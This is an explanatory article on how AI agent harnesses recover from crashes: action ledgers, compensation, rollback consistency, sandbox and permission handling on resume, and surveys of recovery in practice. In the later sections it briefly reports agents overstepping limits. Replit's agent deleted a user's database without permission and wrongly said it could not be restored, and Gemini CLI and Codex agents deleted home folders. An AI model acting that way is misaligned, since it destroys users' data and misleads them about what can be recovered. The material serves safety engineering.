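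Some services have no way to look up a request. For these, *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback that compares values before and after the request. Suppose an agent wants to reduce a customer's credit from $100 to $80. It reads the balance, locks it if the service allows that, and sends the request. If no reply comes, it reads the balance again. If the balance is $80, the request worked. If it is still $100, the agent can send the request again, unless the original could still arrive late, as LIMBO's delayed requests did. If it is $95, the agent can't tell what happened and has to ask a person. Stonebraker and colleagues call the situation "a mess" and note that most platforms assume that services accept repeated requests safely.

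### The price of certainty

Xu's full version handled about one-seventh as many actions as the fail-open one.

| Actions per second | Fail-open | Fail-closed | Fail-closed with a log | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 20.6 | 21.5 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux | 318.8 | 319.2 | 163.2 | 41.9 |

This delay is acceptable for most agents. On Windows, with the data on an external USB drive, the full version added only about 91 milliseconds to the median time per action, and a model usually takes seconds to choose an action. The delay could be more noticeable for slow actions, because the 95th percentile rose by 1.3 seconds. An operator can also use the ledger only for actions that change something outside the sandbox.

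The version with an ordinary log is harder to justify. It ran at about half the speed of the simple fail-closed version and did no better in any of Xu's nine comparisons. It had no recovery procedure that used the log.

The full version also left work unresolved when it couldn't save its evidence. Xu caused a disk error at this step in 100 trials, and 75 ended with the action still in flight. The runtime saves evidence only after sending the request, so the action may well have succeeded. In 25 of the 200 trials in a separate comparison, the action had exactly one effect at the target, as intended, but the runtime never marked it complete.

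So the operator has to choose whether the harness continues or stops when it can't save evidence. If it continues, a full disk doesn't stop the agent, but it may be impossible to reconstruct later what the agent did. Inspect continues by default when it fails to save a checkpoint. If the harness stops, the record stays trustworthy, but the work waits for a person. I would stop for payments and continue for most announcements, but either way the harness should tell the maintainer that the evidence is missing. It can also check that the disk is writable before it sends anything, which would catch a full disk while stopping is still harmless.

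Sealing the evidence protects against a different problem, tampering. The full version detected all 89 confirmed cases, and the version without seals detected none. The seal depends on a secret key, which has to stay outside the sandbox so that the agent's commands can't read it.

### Reversing an effect

Even after the harness confirms that an action succeeded, the action's effect may need to be undone. For example, an agent may book a hotel for a trip and then find that there are no flights.

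The usual remedy comes from databases. A long transaction holds on to data that other transactions need. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other transactions run between them. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or it runs compensating transactions to amend what was done. Stonebraker and colleagues tested sagas in a simulated online shop where each payment took an extra second. The shop handled 2 orders a second when it held on to the data throughout each order, and 15.9 with sagas.

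Unlike rollback, compensation undoes an action without restoring the earlier state. Suppose a shop has 10 bicycles. An agent reserves one, then another customer reserves one, which leaves 8. If the agent's order fails, resetting the stock to 10 would erase the other customer's reservation. The right compensation is to add one bicycle, which gives 9. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* states the general aim, which is to undo one transaction's effects while preserving the effects of transactions that depended on it.

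A bicycle reservation is easy to reverse, but it can affect other customers before it is reversed. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) notes that other services can see an effect until the compensation runs, so another customer might find the last bicycle reserved and buy one elsewhere.

A sent email can't be reversed. The sender can send a correction, but subscribers have already read the first message. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, called actions that cannot be undone "real" and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. Stonebraker and colleagues conclude that an irreversible step has to come last in its workflow. In the library upgrade, the model broke this rule by requesting the announcement while the package manager was still rewriting the lock file.

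Compensation also depends on the ledger. If the ledger doesn't show whether a payment went through, a refund may return money that the supplier never received. A crash can interrupt the refund too, and a new harness might then issue it again. Stonebraker and colleagues therefore log each compensation as a separate step, so that the log shows which ones finished before a crash. A refund also needs permission, because it moves money just as a payment does. *Agent libOS* doesn't issue compensations itself and would require separate authorization for one.

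### An agent that cancels its own bookings

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies sagas to agents. RAC logs each tool call and pairs it with a tool that reverses it, such as `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, and then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes through the log backward and reverses each call, using details such as the confirmation number from each booking. It then tells the model what it has undone.

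In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people one at a time, and the third booking always failed. It then had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, while two versions of an ordinary agent, one with instructions for recovering from failures, failed every run. With the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that a log and a list of cancellation tools don't guarantee a clean result. In these tests, a language model chose the cancellation tool for most actions. Developers can also declare these pairs in advance, which should be more reliable.

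A lost reply would cause more trouble than the failures in this test. If a booking succeeds but its reply never arrives, RAC has no confirmation number to cancel it with. RAC may also treat the timeout as temporary and book again.

RAC assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because stopping at every tool without a compensation would block harmless operations such as printing text. But the tool that sends the announcement has no compensation either, so RAC would skip it and could report a complete rollback even though subscribers had already received the announcement. It would be safer for developers to label each tool as harmless, reversible or irreversible.

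### Holding irreversible actions until the end

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of this kind. It carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds irreversible ones until the task is ready to commit. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings at once but queues the email, and the agent receives only a notice that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

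To test this, they ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had abandoned the plan to send it.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Sagas | 400 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email labeled incorrectly | 300 of 500 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods made no mistakes either, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the labels, which developers have to write by hand.

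The advantage was smaller for ordinary recovery. In a test on customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restarting from a checkpoint and at most two for any other method.

Holding an email back shortens the period of uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The harness can still crash at the moment of release. Mohammadi and colleagues used only small tests of the code itself to check their protection against duplicates after a crash. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. The agent also can't use the real reply to an action until the task commits. For example, it can't get the web address of its announcement to use in a later step.

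Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, delay more than Atomix does. Cordon applies file changes to a separate copy of the project and puts every outgoing action in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks the changes and the outgoing actions together before releasing any of them. Its rules for a crash depend on how far the task had got:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
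| Prepared, with no sign that anything ran | Aborts |
| Partly executed | Asks a person to review it |
| Being checked | Checks it again |
| Approved, but not yet committed | Finishes if the saved files still match its list, otherwise rolls back |
| Outgoing action already sent | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Because these rules favor certainty, a crash in the middle of a long build would leave the task waiting for a person, even if the build had changed nothing outside the copy. The harness could instead safely discard the copy and start the build again.

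The published tests cover other parts of the system. In 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful action, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files, Cordon stopped all 45 before the action took effect, while existing kinds of safeguards stopped 14. Cordon also undid a failed step correctly in all 15 rollback trials. Git's `restore` command failed all 15 because it left new files behind. A full reset that also deleted new files failed three because Git didn't restore the files' permissions. Cordon itself kept running in all of these trials, so the crash rules still need a test like Xu's.

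## Checking that it is safe to resume: a study of rollback in five systems

Even with a record of every action's outcome, a harness can resume from a state in which the conversation and the files don't match. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and records that they passed. After a crash, the harness restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the fix. The record is accurate and the files are an exact copy of an earlier version, but the agent never tested that version. If it trusts the record, it may release the code with the bug still in it.

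*Safe to Resume?*, published in August 2026, tests five systems for failures like this one. LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, Hermes is a general-purpose agent, Cline is a coding agent that runs in an editor, and E2B provides sandboxes. (The paper's first author, Guanlong Wu, isn't the Wu who worked on Crab.)

### One valid history

The researchers define a requirement they call execution continuity. After a recovery, the agent's saved state, earlier decisions, assumptions and effects on the outside world must all fit a single history that could have happened without a rollback.

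Rollback can easily violate this requirement because it combines states from different times. Suppose the harness saved a checkpoint at 2:00 and restores it at 3:00. The files return to their 2:00 state, but outside services remain in their 3:00 state. A memory store that the checkpoint didn't cover may still be in its 2:55 state, or may have restarted empty. Each of these states is valid by itself, but they may never have existed at the same time.

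In the bug example, no uninterrupted run could reach the restored state, which has a passing test result for an unfixed file. In other cases, the restored state looks fine but permits a step that an uninterrupted run would not. For example, a restored approval may let the agent repeat a payment.

### Five failures

A checkpoint has missing state when it leaves out something inside the system that the agent needs. For example, an agent might check a deployment file and record that it is valid, but the file is in a temporary folder that the checkpoint doesn't cover. After a crash, the harness rebuilds the folder from a template, and the agent deploys a file it never checked. The state left out can also be newer than the restored checkpoint. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that a complete rollback also has to undo unfinished writes to the agent's long-term memory.

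State is mismatched when a checkpoint contains all the parts but they were saved at different moments. Under the study's test, if one saved part reflects an event, the others must reflect everything that led to it. For example, if the saved conversation contains "tests passed", the saved files must contain the fix that made the tests pass.

The outside world may also have changed since the checkpoint. An agent's checkpoint might include a list of employees who should receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company and the harness then restores the old list, the agent could send the next document to a former employee.

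A repeated step can turn out differently, because models and many tools don't always give the same result. The study's example is a release test that runs a random selection of checks. The first run finds a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. The second run selects other checks, misses the defect and passes. Repeated rollbacks make a miss more likely. If each run has an 80% chance of finding the defect, the chance that at least one of five runs misses it is 67%.

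Finally, a rollback can erase the record of an external effect. Suppose an agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before recording the key's name. The restored agent asks again and gets a second key. It manages the second key properly, but the first stays active and untracked.

A wider checkpoint can fix missing and mismatched state if it saves every part at the same moment, as Crab and DeltaBox try to do. It has to include the conversation, which a snapshot of the sandbox leaves out when the harness runs outside the sandbox.

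A checkpoint can't fix the other three, because it can't roll back a service that someone else runs or make a model choose the same action again. A replay log such as Restate's helps only with steps it recorded before the crash.

### The measurement

The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of the five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. Terminal-Bench supplied 241 of the tasks. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved command-line work, databases and a simulated household. The model was DeepSeek-v4.

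The researchers let each task finish, picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it with the system's own tools and reran the later steps where necessary. They reran the steps three times to see whether the results differed. Language-model agents did most of the analysis. One collected the record of the run, another worked out which events depended on which states, a third listed possible failures, and a fourth confirmed them by performing the rollback.

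| System | What it mainly restores | Missing state | Mismatched state | Changed outside world | Different repeat | Forgotten effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The framework's own record | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | The framework's own record | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Project files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
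| E2B | The sandbox's files and memory | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All five | – | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B's zeros support the case for saving files and memory together. Hermes and Cline save more than one part without coordinating them, so the parts can end up mismatched. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files and the task history separately. LangGraph and CrewAI avoid mismatches mainly because they save only their own records and not the files.

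A low failure rate isn't always a good sign. CrewAI had no failures caused by changes in the outside world. The researchers attribute this to its checkpoint, which came from the start of the task, before the agent had learned anything about that world. Restoring such an early checkpoint preserves very little work. The researchers caution against using the table as a security ranking because the systems save checkpoints at different times.

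The analysis counted state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. This includes many ordinary errors, so the rates also don't mean that two-thirds of recoveries lead to a security breach. Choosing a random checkpoint probably raised the rates too, because a harness normally restores the latest checkpoint after a crash, when the parts have had less time to become inconsistent.

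Forgotten effects are probably more common in real use than in the table, because few of the benchmark tasks changed anything at an outside service. An agent that sends invoices all day would have many more chances to forget that it had sent one.

The automated analysis seems reliable. The researchers checked every case by hand and found that about 3% of the reported missing-state failures were false alarms. The analysis also missed one in ten of the forgotten effects. The researchers also showed that an attacker can deliberately cause these kinds of failures.

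### Changing the order doesn't help

The researchers tested whether saving the checkpoint at the right moment prevents forgotten effects. They used 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. In one version, the agent acted and then saved its progress, and in the other it saved before acting. The researchers caused a failure between the two steps and then resumed the workflow.

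| Order | Failed recoveries | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then save | 90 of 96 | The agent acts twice |
| Save, then act | 93 of 96 | The agent never acts |

These numbers are high because every failure came at the worst moment, so they don't predict how often the problem occurs in practice. They do show that a checkpoint can't replace an idempotency key or an action ledger.

The researchers recommend such keys and records, or transactions that cover both the agent's progress and the outside action. They also recommend more exact wording in saved state. They found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when or where the agent resumed, including "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). For example, "install the latest version" in a saved plan may refer to a different version after a restart, which giving the version number would avoid.

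Finally, the researchers recommend saving the procedure, the conditions for success and the relevant details of the environment. A restored agent instructed to run the full test suite before editing anything has fewer ways to depart from the original run. They didn't build or test a system with all these defenses.

### Checking the library upgrade

The five failures suggest checks for the library upgrade. The harness died while the package manager was rewriting the lock file and a request to send the announcement was in progress. We assume that the new harness has already shut down everything left from the old run and keeps an action ledger outside the sandbox.

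1. **Restore the restrictions.** Before it calls the model, the harness loads the latest permissions from outside the sandbox. It then tests the sandbox by trying something forbidden, such as writing a file outside the project. If the write succeeds, the harness stops.
2. **Bring the parts into line.** It restores the lock file, reinstalls the packages listed there and starts a new test server. It also tells the model what it has changed, as *Planarian* requires.
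3. **Compare fingerprints.** A fingerprint is a short code computed from the contents of files, which changes if the files change. When the tests passed, the harness stored a fingerprint of the project, the lock file and the list of installed packages with the result. The result counts only while the fingerprint still matches.
4. **Treat the approval as spent.** The ledger lists the announcement as in flight, so its approval is used up even if the checkpoint shows it as unused. The harness may still repeat the original request while its idempotency key is valid, but a new request needs a new approval.
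5. **Read outside state again.** The harness looks up the announcement at the service, which is the reconciliation that a ledger makes possible. It also checks whether the library's publisher has withdrawn the new version and whether the maintainer has changed the project in the meantime.
6. **Rerun the cheap checks.** Once the package manager has finished the upgrade, the harness runs the tests again, which takes a few minutes. If they fail once and then pass, it reports both results instead of keeping the better one.
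7. **Stop if an outcome is still unknown.** If the service can't confirm whether the announcement went out, the harness holds it and asks the maintainer. The agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

In this example, step 3 catches a problem that the crash didn't cause. The tests passed before the package manager began rewriting the lock file, so their result never applied to the upgraded project. The agent would have announced an untested release even without the crash. The harness should therefore compare fingerprints before every release, not just after a recovery.

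A fingerprint covers only what the harness includes in it. If the tests depend on a database or an outside service, their result can change while the files stay the same. The harness should store fingerprints outside the sandbox, because a command that can rewrite both the files and their fingerprint can make an old result look current.

Approvals that have already been used need the same protection. *ACRFence* (Zheng et al.) cites a report that single-use tokens in Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and keys, reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot. The snapshot had restored the record of which tokens were unused.

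### Permissions in a resumed session

A crash shouldn't give an agent more freedom than it had before. In Claude Code, that can depend on how the user reopens the session. Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, in its November 2026 version, describes what happens in a terminal:

| Permission mode before the crash | Reopened with `claude --continue` | Chosen from the list of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass, which skips almost all permission prompts | The mode a new session would have | The mode a new session would have |
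| Plan, for research before editing | Plan | Plan |
| Manual, which asks before most actions | Manual, unless a settings file gives another default | The mode a new session would have |
| Auto, in which a second model reviews actions | Auto, if the account still qualifies | The mode a new session would have |

It is sensible not to restore bypass mode, because a user who turned off the prompts for one job then has to make that choice again. Manual mode is handled less well. Anthropic says new terminal sessions now normally start in auto mode, so a maintainer who had been approving each action by hand could choose the crashed session from the list and find a second model approving actions instead.

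Claude Code rereads its standard settings files when it starts, so it applies any rule that the maintainer added after the crash. It drops any access to extra folders that the user granted for the session. It doesn't rerun a tool call that the crash interrupted, and it adds notes about unfinished background work to the conversation.

But Claude Code can also lose restrictions when it resumes a session. The sandbox for shell commands is off by default, and a user can turn it on for a single session with the `--settings` option. Claude Code doesn't restore that option, so the resumed session would have no sandbox unless the user passed the option again. A session may also use a custom agent with a limited set of tools. If Claude Code can't find that agent's definition when it resumes, it shows a warning and continues with the default tools, although refusing to continue would be safer.

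Codex keeps the original transcript, plan history and approvals when it resumes a run, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. Users can set a different sandbox or approval policy as they resume. If the current folder differs from the saved one, Codex asks which to use, according to OpenAI's command reference. Keeping a general approval, such as permission to run the tests, saves the user from answering the same question twice. An approval for one announcement should expire after its first use, but OpenAI's guide doesn't explain how Codex would distinguish it from a general approval.

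Both products can also create the mismatch from the bug example. Claude Code's rewind command restores the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic warns that rewinding doesn't undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude had already edited that file with its own tools. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes a rollback that removes recent turns from the model's context, so a program that uses this rollback has to restore the files separately.

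### When the sandbox can't start

Recovery often moves a session to a new container or another machine, where the sandbox may not work. For example, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux needs two extra packages. One of them, bubblewrap, can't isolate commands under the default security policy in recent versions of Ubuntu.

If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an older guide, adds that Claude Code shows a warning, but this may go unseen during an overnight run. Permission rules still control which commands may run, but they don't limit what a running command can access.

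The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable. Anthropic suggests it for organizations that require the sandbox for security. Those organizations should also set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, because otherwise the model can ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox.

Codex is stricter. If bubblewrap isn't installed, it tries a bundled replacement. If that can't work either, it shows a warning at startup, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) reports that shell commands fail on the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which can't support the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) lists version 0.150.0 as the release that made sandboxes fail closed on Linux and Windows.

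Some containers block the operations that Codex's sandbox needs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* then tells users to make the container provide the isolation and explicitly select full access. This is better than an automatic fallback because a person has to decide that the container is safe enough. After a crash, that decision should apply only if the replacement container has the same protections.

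Both products also block an action when its automatic safety review fails to complete. Codex doesn't run the action if the reviewer crashes or times out, and Claude Code denies it if the server returns no verdict.

An agent running without a sandbox can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's description of a Codex bug in which the model deleted a user's home directory by mistake. The bug occurred most often when users had enabled full access without a sandbox or automatic review. A model that has just lost part of its working environment may be more likely to try cleanup commands, so recovery is a bad time to remove the sandbox.

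A sandbox that blocks all work also creates a risk, because users may well turn it off to get anything done. In *Linux sandbox*, a user on Google's developer forum reported that after an update, every command the agent tried in sandboxed mode failed, including `echo foo`, which only prints a word. An error that names the missing package or the blocked operation makes users more likely to fix the sandbox than to turn it off.

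### Delay and interruptions

Suppose the first five checks take 20 seconds and the tests take four minutes. If an agent crashes once in an eight-hour run, running them all adds less than 1% to the working time. But if the agent also rolls back 30 times to try different approaches, running every check each time would take more than two hours.

The harness can avoid most of that delay by postponing the slow checks. It has to restore the restrictions before the agent does anything, but it can mark the old test result as out of date and rerun the tests only when the agent needs a passing result, such as before publishing a release. Until then, the agent can keep editing files.

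The harm from interrupting people is harder to estimate. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each one. If a harness asked the maintainer to confirm every restored file and permission, the maintainer might approve the one doubtful announcement along with the rest.

An agent in a working sandbox asks for permission less often because it can act freely inside the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. If a recovery replaced the sandbox with manual approval, the maintainer could therefore face about six times as many prompts while also dealing with the crash.

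The harness should resolve what it can and refer only the rest to the maintainer. It can also make the question easy to answer: "I sent the version 4.2 announcement at 2:14 and got no reply. It wasn't in the list of posts at 2:20. Can you see it?" If the maintainer is asleep, the announcement has to wait until morning, but the upgrade and the tests can continue.

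## Recovery in real use: 128 public reports

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers chose the failures. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) instead looked for public reports from people who had relied on recovery in their own work. The study covers 50 systems and evidence up to November 9, 2026. Of these systems, 26 are coding harnesses, such as Aider and OpenCode, and 12 are persistent runtimes, which are platforms such as n8n and OpenHands that keep agents running. The other 12 are research runtimes that propose a way to make agents recover or run more reliably.

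Hapuarachchi graded each system on eight recovery mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does | Harnesses and persistent runtimes with a real-use report (of 38) | Research runtimes that measured it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | Continues from saved state | 27 | 1 |
| Retry and timeout | Repeats or ends a failed step | 20 | 2 |
| Rollback | Undoes changes to the agent's own state | 15 | 6 |
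| Compensation | Reverses effects on outside services | 0 | 3 |
| Validation | Checks work before accepting it | 7 | 6 |
| Human approval | Lets a person approve or interrupt an action | 22 | 2 |
| Sandboxing | Limits what commands can reach | 12 | 0 |
| Trace logs | Keep a record that can help with repairs | 25 | 2 |

The study graded the evidence for each mechanism on a five-level scale: not found, documented, demonstrated in an example or test, measured in a paper or benchmark, and used in a real run. The top grade required an identifiable person's account of a particular run or incident. Feature requests and general statements such as "I always use undo" didn't count. For each mechanism with the top grade, the study also recorded whether the run recovered.

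Two AI coders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded all 50 systems without seeing each other's work. They gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. Other AI agents settled the rest from saved copies of the sources, without knowing which model had given which grade. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label and outcome against the evidence. No second person graded the systems independently. The outcomes are less certain than the grades, because in 35 cases the coders agreed that someone had used a mechanism but disagreed about how well it had worked.

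### One full recovery in 27 attempts to resume

Of the 128 reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. The other 10 are unclear.

Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in only 1 of 27 reports, with 13 partial recoveries and 13 failures. Rollback worked fully in only 1 of 15. Trace logs did better, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, but a person has to read the log and make the repair. Failures may also be undercounted, since someone whose log was no help may not have mentioned it.

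Recovery was complete in 7 of the 22 reports involving human approval and failed in 9. Some users stopped an agent stuck in a loop. In one failure, a Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stalled package installation, and the agent then ran a delete command on the user's home folders.

### Aider's undo and the user's own edits

Aider commits each of its edits to Git so that the `/undo` command can go back to the previous commit. Hapuarachchi cites a user who ran `/undo` and removed a bad edit, but also lost their own uncommitted work, which Git couldn't restore because it had no copy.

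Hapuarachchi is a little generous in writing that the mechanism did exactly what it was built for, since Aider's release history lists a similar problem as a bug. Version 0.27.0 restricted `/undo` to files in the last commit, so that it no longer overwrote uncommitted changes in other files.

This still left edits to the same files at risk. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, which compares the code of three coding agents, describes a later version of Aider that refuses to undo a commit if any of its files have uncommitted changes. According to Aider's *Git integration*, the tool also commits the user's existing changes to a file before editing it. A refusal can be inconvenient, but the user can save the new edits and try again.

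Other tools discard the user's later edits when they restore files. In the version of Codex that OpenOxide examined, undo is designed to restore the files as they were before the agent's turn, even if the user has edited them since. The documentation for Kiro, another coding agent, warns that returning to a checkpoint removes manual edits made after it.

### Kilo Code's revert and the sub-agents

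In the second report, a Kilo Code user found that the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. This left the project inconsistent, and the user had to find the remaining changes by hand. Suppose the main agent renames a function and a sub-agent updates the files that call it. After the revert, the function has its old name again, but those files still use the new one, so the project no longer works.

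The cause may be where the tool records changes. Kilo Code now runs on OpenCode's server and offers parallel sub-agents, according to Root.cz's *Nový Kilo Code agent pre VS Code*. OpenCode's revert restores the files listed in the conversation's history from a chosen message onward. If a sub-agent's edits are recorded in a separate conversation, revert will miss them.

Cursor has the same gap. In the forum thread *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, its support staff called the problem a known issue and suggested `git reset`. The form that restores files also discards the user's own uncommitted edits, so it can cause the loss the Aider user reported.

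Comparing the whole folder with a snapshot, as AgentRewind does, would catch the sub-agents' edits too, but it wouldn't protect the user's own.

### A session that stayed locked

Hapuarachchi found that in typical reports about resuming, the session had lost its settings or users had to delete stale locks by hand before they could resume it. OpenClaw has had the stale-lock problem, and its code shows how it can happen.

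OpenClaw saves each conversation in a file. Before writing to it, a process creates a lock file containing its process number and the time, so that two processes don't write at once. Another process that needs the conversation waits ten seconds by default, then reports an error. It can remove a lock if the process that created it has exited, but a hung process still appears to be running. The code change *fix: release stale session locks and add watchdog for hung API calls* addresses a case where OpenClaw's main process held a lock while waiting for a model reply that never came. OpenClaw now releases locks after five minutes by default and removes stale ones when it starts.

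An operator running OpenClaw in several containers reported in *Multi-instance session lock timeout causes slow or missing replies* that new commands hung or returned nothing after interrupted runs. The operator found old lock files in the session folders. Containers may make this worse, because a new container reuses low process numbers, which can make an old lock look valid.

The lock protected the conversation from two processes writing to it at once, but the user lost time and replies and had to work out which file to delete. Deleting the lock, or letting OpenClaw's five-minute limit release it, is safe only if the old process can no longer write.

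### Why these are not failure rates

People file bug reports when something breaks, and for 98 of the 128 labels, the only operator evidence is GitHub issues. Suppose a harness resumes 10,000 sessions and 100 of them fail. If one in five failures leads to a public report but only one in a thousand successes does, there will be 20 reports of failure and about 10 of success. Two-thirds of the public reports would then describe failures, although the true failure rate is 1%.

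The study also gives each system at most one label per mechanism, so a harness that resumes thousands of sessions a day counts the same as one with a few dozen users.

Successful recoveries usually become public only when the original mistake was dramatic. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin without permission. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but Replit's checkpoints reversed the damage, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before answering.

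A fair measurement would include every recovery attempt, even those nobody complained about. It would count a recovery as successful only if the files, conversation and permissions matched, no outside action had happened twice, and the user's edits were still there. It couldn't rely on the harness alone to check this, because the harness may not detect a duplicate payment or a missing restriction. Detecting a failure rate of around 1% would take hundreds of attempts.

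Harness developers could collect these figures, but Hapuarachchi found that they seldom publish measurements of their own recovery.

### What 433 deployed systems do when a container restarts

Some of these faults can be found in a system's code, without relying on complaints. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined 433 open-source agent systems that use LangGraph and run in containers. Platforms such as Docker are built around disposable containers, while LangGraph relies on conversations and paused runs surviving. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to find conflicts between LangGraph's documentation and that of the container platforms, checked its findings by hand, and reduced them to 14 requirements. They then read each system's code and settings to see which requirements it met.

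| Requirement | Systems judged | Systems that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 99 (37%) |
| Saved state survives replacement of the container | 265 | 110 (42%) |
| A run waiting for a person survives a restart | 56 | 23 (41%) |
| Sandboxes and paid resources don't depend on shutdown code for their release | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Running work has time to finish before a forced stop | 8 | 8 (100%) |

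Of the 99 systems that lose their state on a restart, 77 include no persistent storage. The other 22 include it but don't save the agent's state there. The last row comes from two conflicting default settings. LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a stop signal, but Docker kills the container after 10 seconds.

Saving state isn't enough to finish the work, either. Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 could not resume an interrupted run, even though 28 of those 54 kept their saved state through a restart.

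To test their predictions, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and caused restarts, kills and container replacements. For tests that interrupted a run, a proxy delayed a model request so that the failure came while the agent was working. They repeated each test three times. All seven predicted successes that they could score occurred, as did 14 of the 16 predicted failures. One system, for example, kept its completed steps after a kill but listed the run as "in progress" and never resumed it. With another, resending the request repeated every model call from the interrupted run.

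Both wrong predictions were about the same system, whose ready-made container image had safeguards that weren't visible in its repository. Mastouri and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds because they left out unclear cases. But these two errors show that the rates could also be too high for systems that rely on such images. The sample consists of public Python projects with at least 10 GitHub stars, so companies' private systems may do better or worse.

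The researchers also found 122 repairs in public project histories and judged that only two-thirds fully solved the problem. Of 13 repairs meant to let running work finish before a stop, 11 kept the 10-second limit. Of 23 repairs for interrupted runs, eight reported the run without resuming it, and the researchers counted these as partial. That judgment seems harsh when the run may have contacted an outside service.

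### Compensation without users

Research and practice have focused on different mechanisms. Of the 12 research runtimes in Hapuarachchi's study, compensation is described for six and has been measured for three. None of the 38 harnesses and persistent runtimes offers it for the effects of an agent's actions on outside services. Langflow and Letta come closest, since they clean up their own writes when a later step fails. Harnesses instead try to prevent harmful effects with sandboxes and human approval, which 37 of the 38 at least document.

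Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone operating 11 of the 12 research runtimes. The exception, AgentScope, is a general framework for building agents, and the evidence for its use comes from its own vendor. Crab and DeltaBox likewise have benchmark results but no reported use. The search was limited and two of the 12 runtimes have no released code, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody uses these systems. Hapuarachchi discloses having co-written RAC, one of the 12.

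Compensation is harder to ship than file rollback because a harness can save any file in the same way, but it needs a specific way to reverse each action at each service. Companies have begun to sell wider rollback tools. Rubrik's "rewind" feature, released in August 2025, uses snapshots to restore files, databases, configurations and code. But Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

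Hapuarachchi recommends that researchers put their methods into an existing harness and collect reports from operators instead of running another benchmark. That would show whether anyone uses the methods, but the reports would have the same bias toward failure. A harness that counted its own recovery attempts and checked the results at the outside services would provide better evidence.
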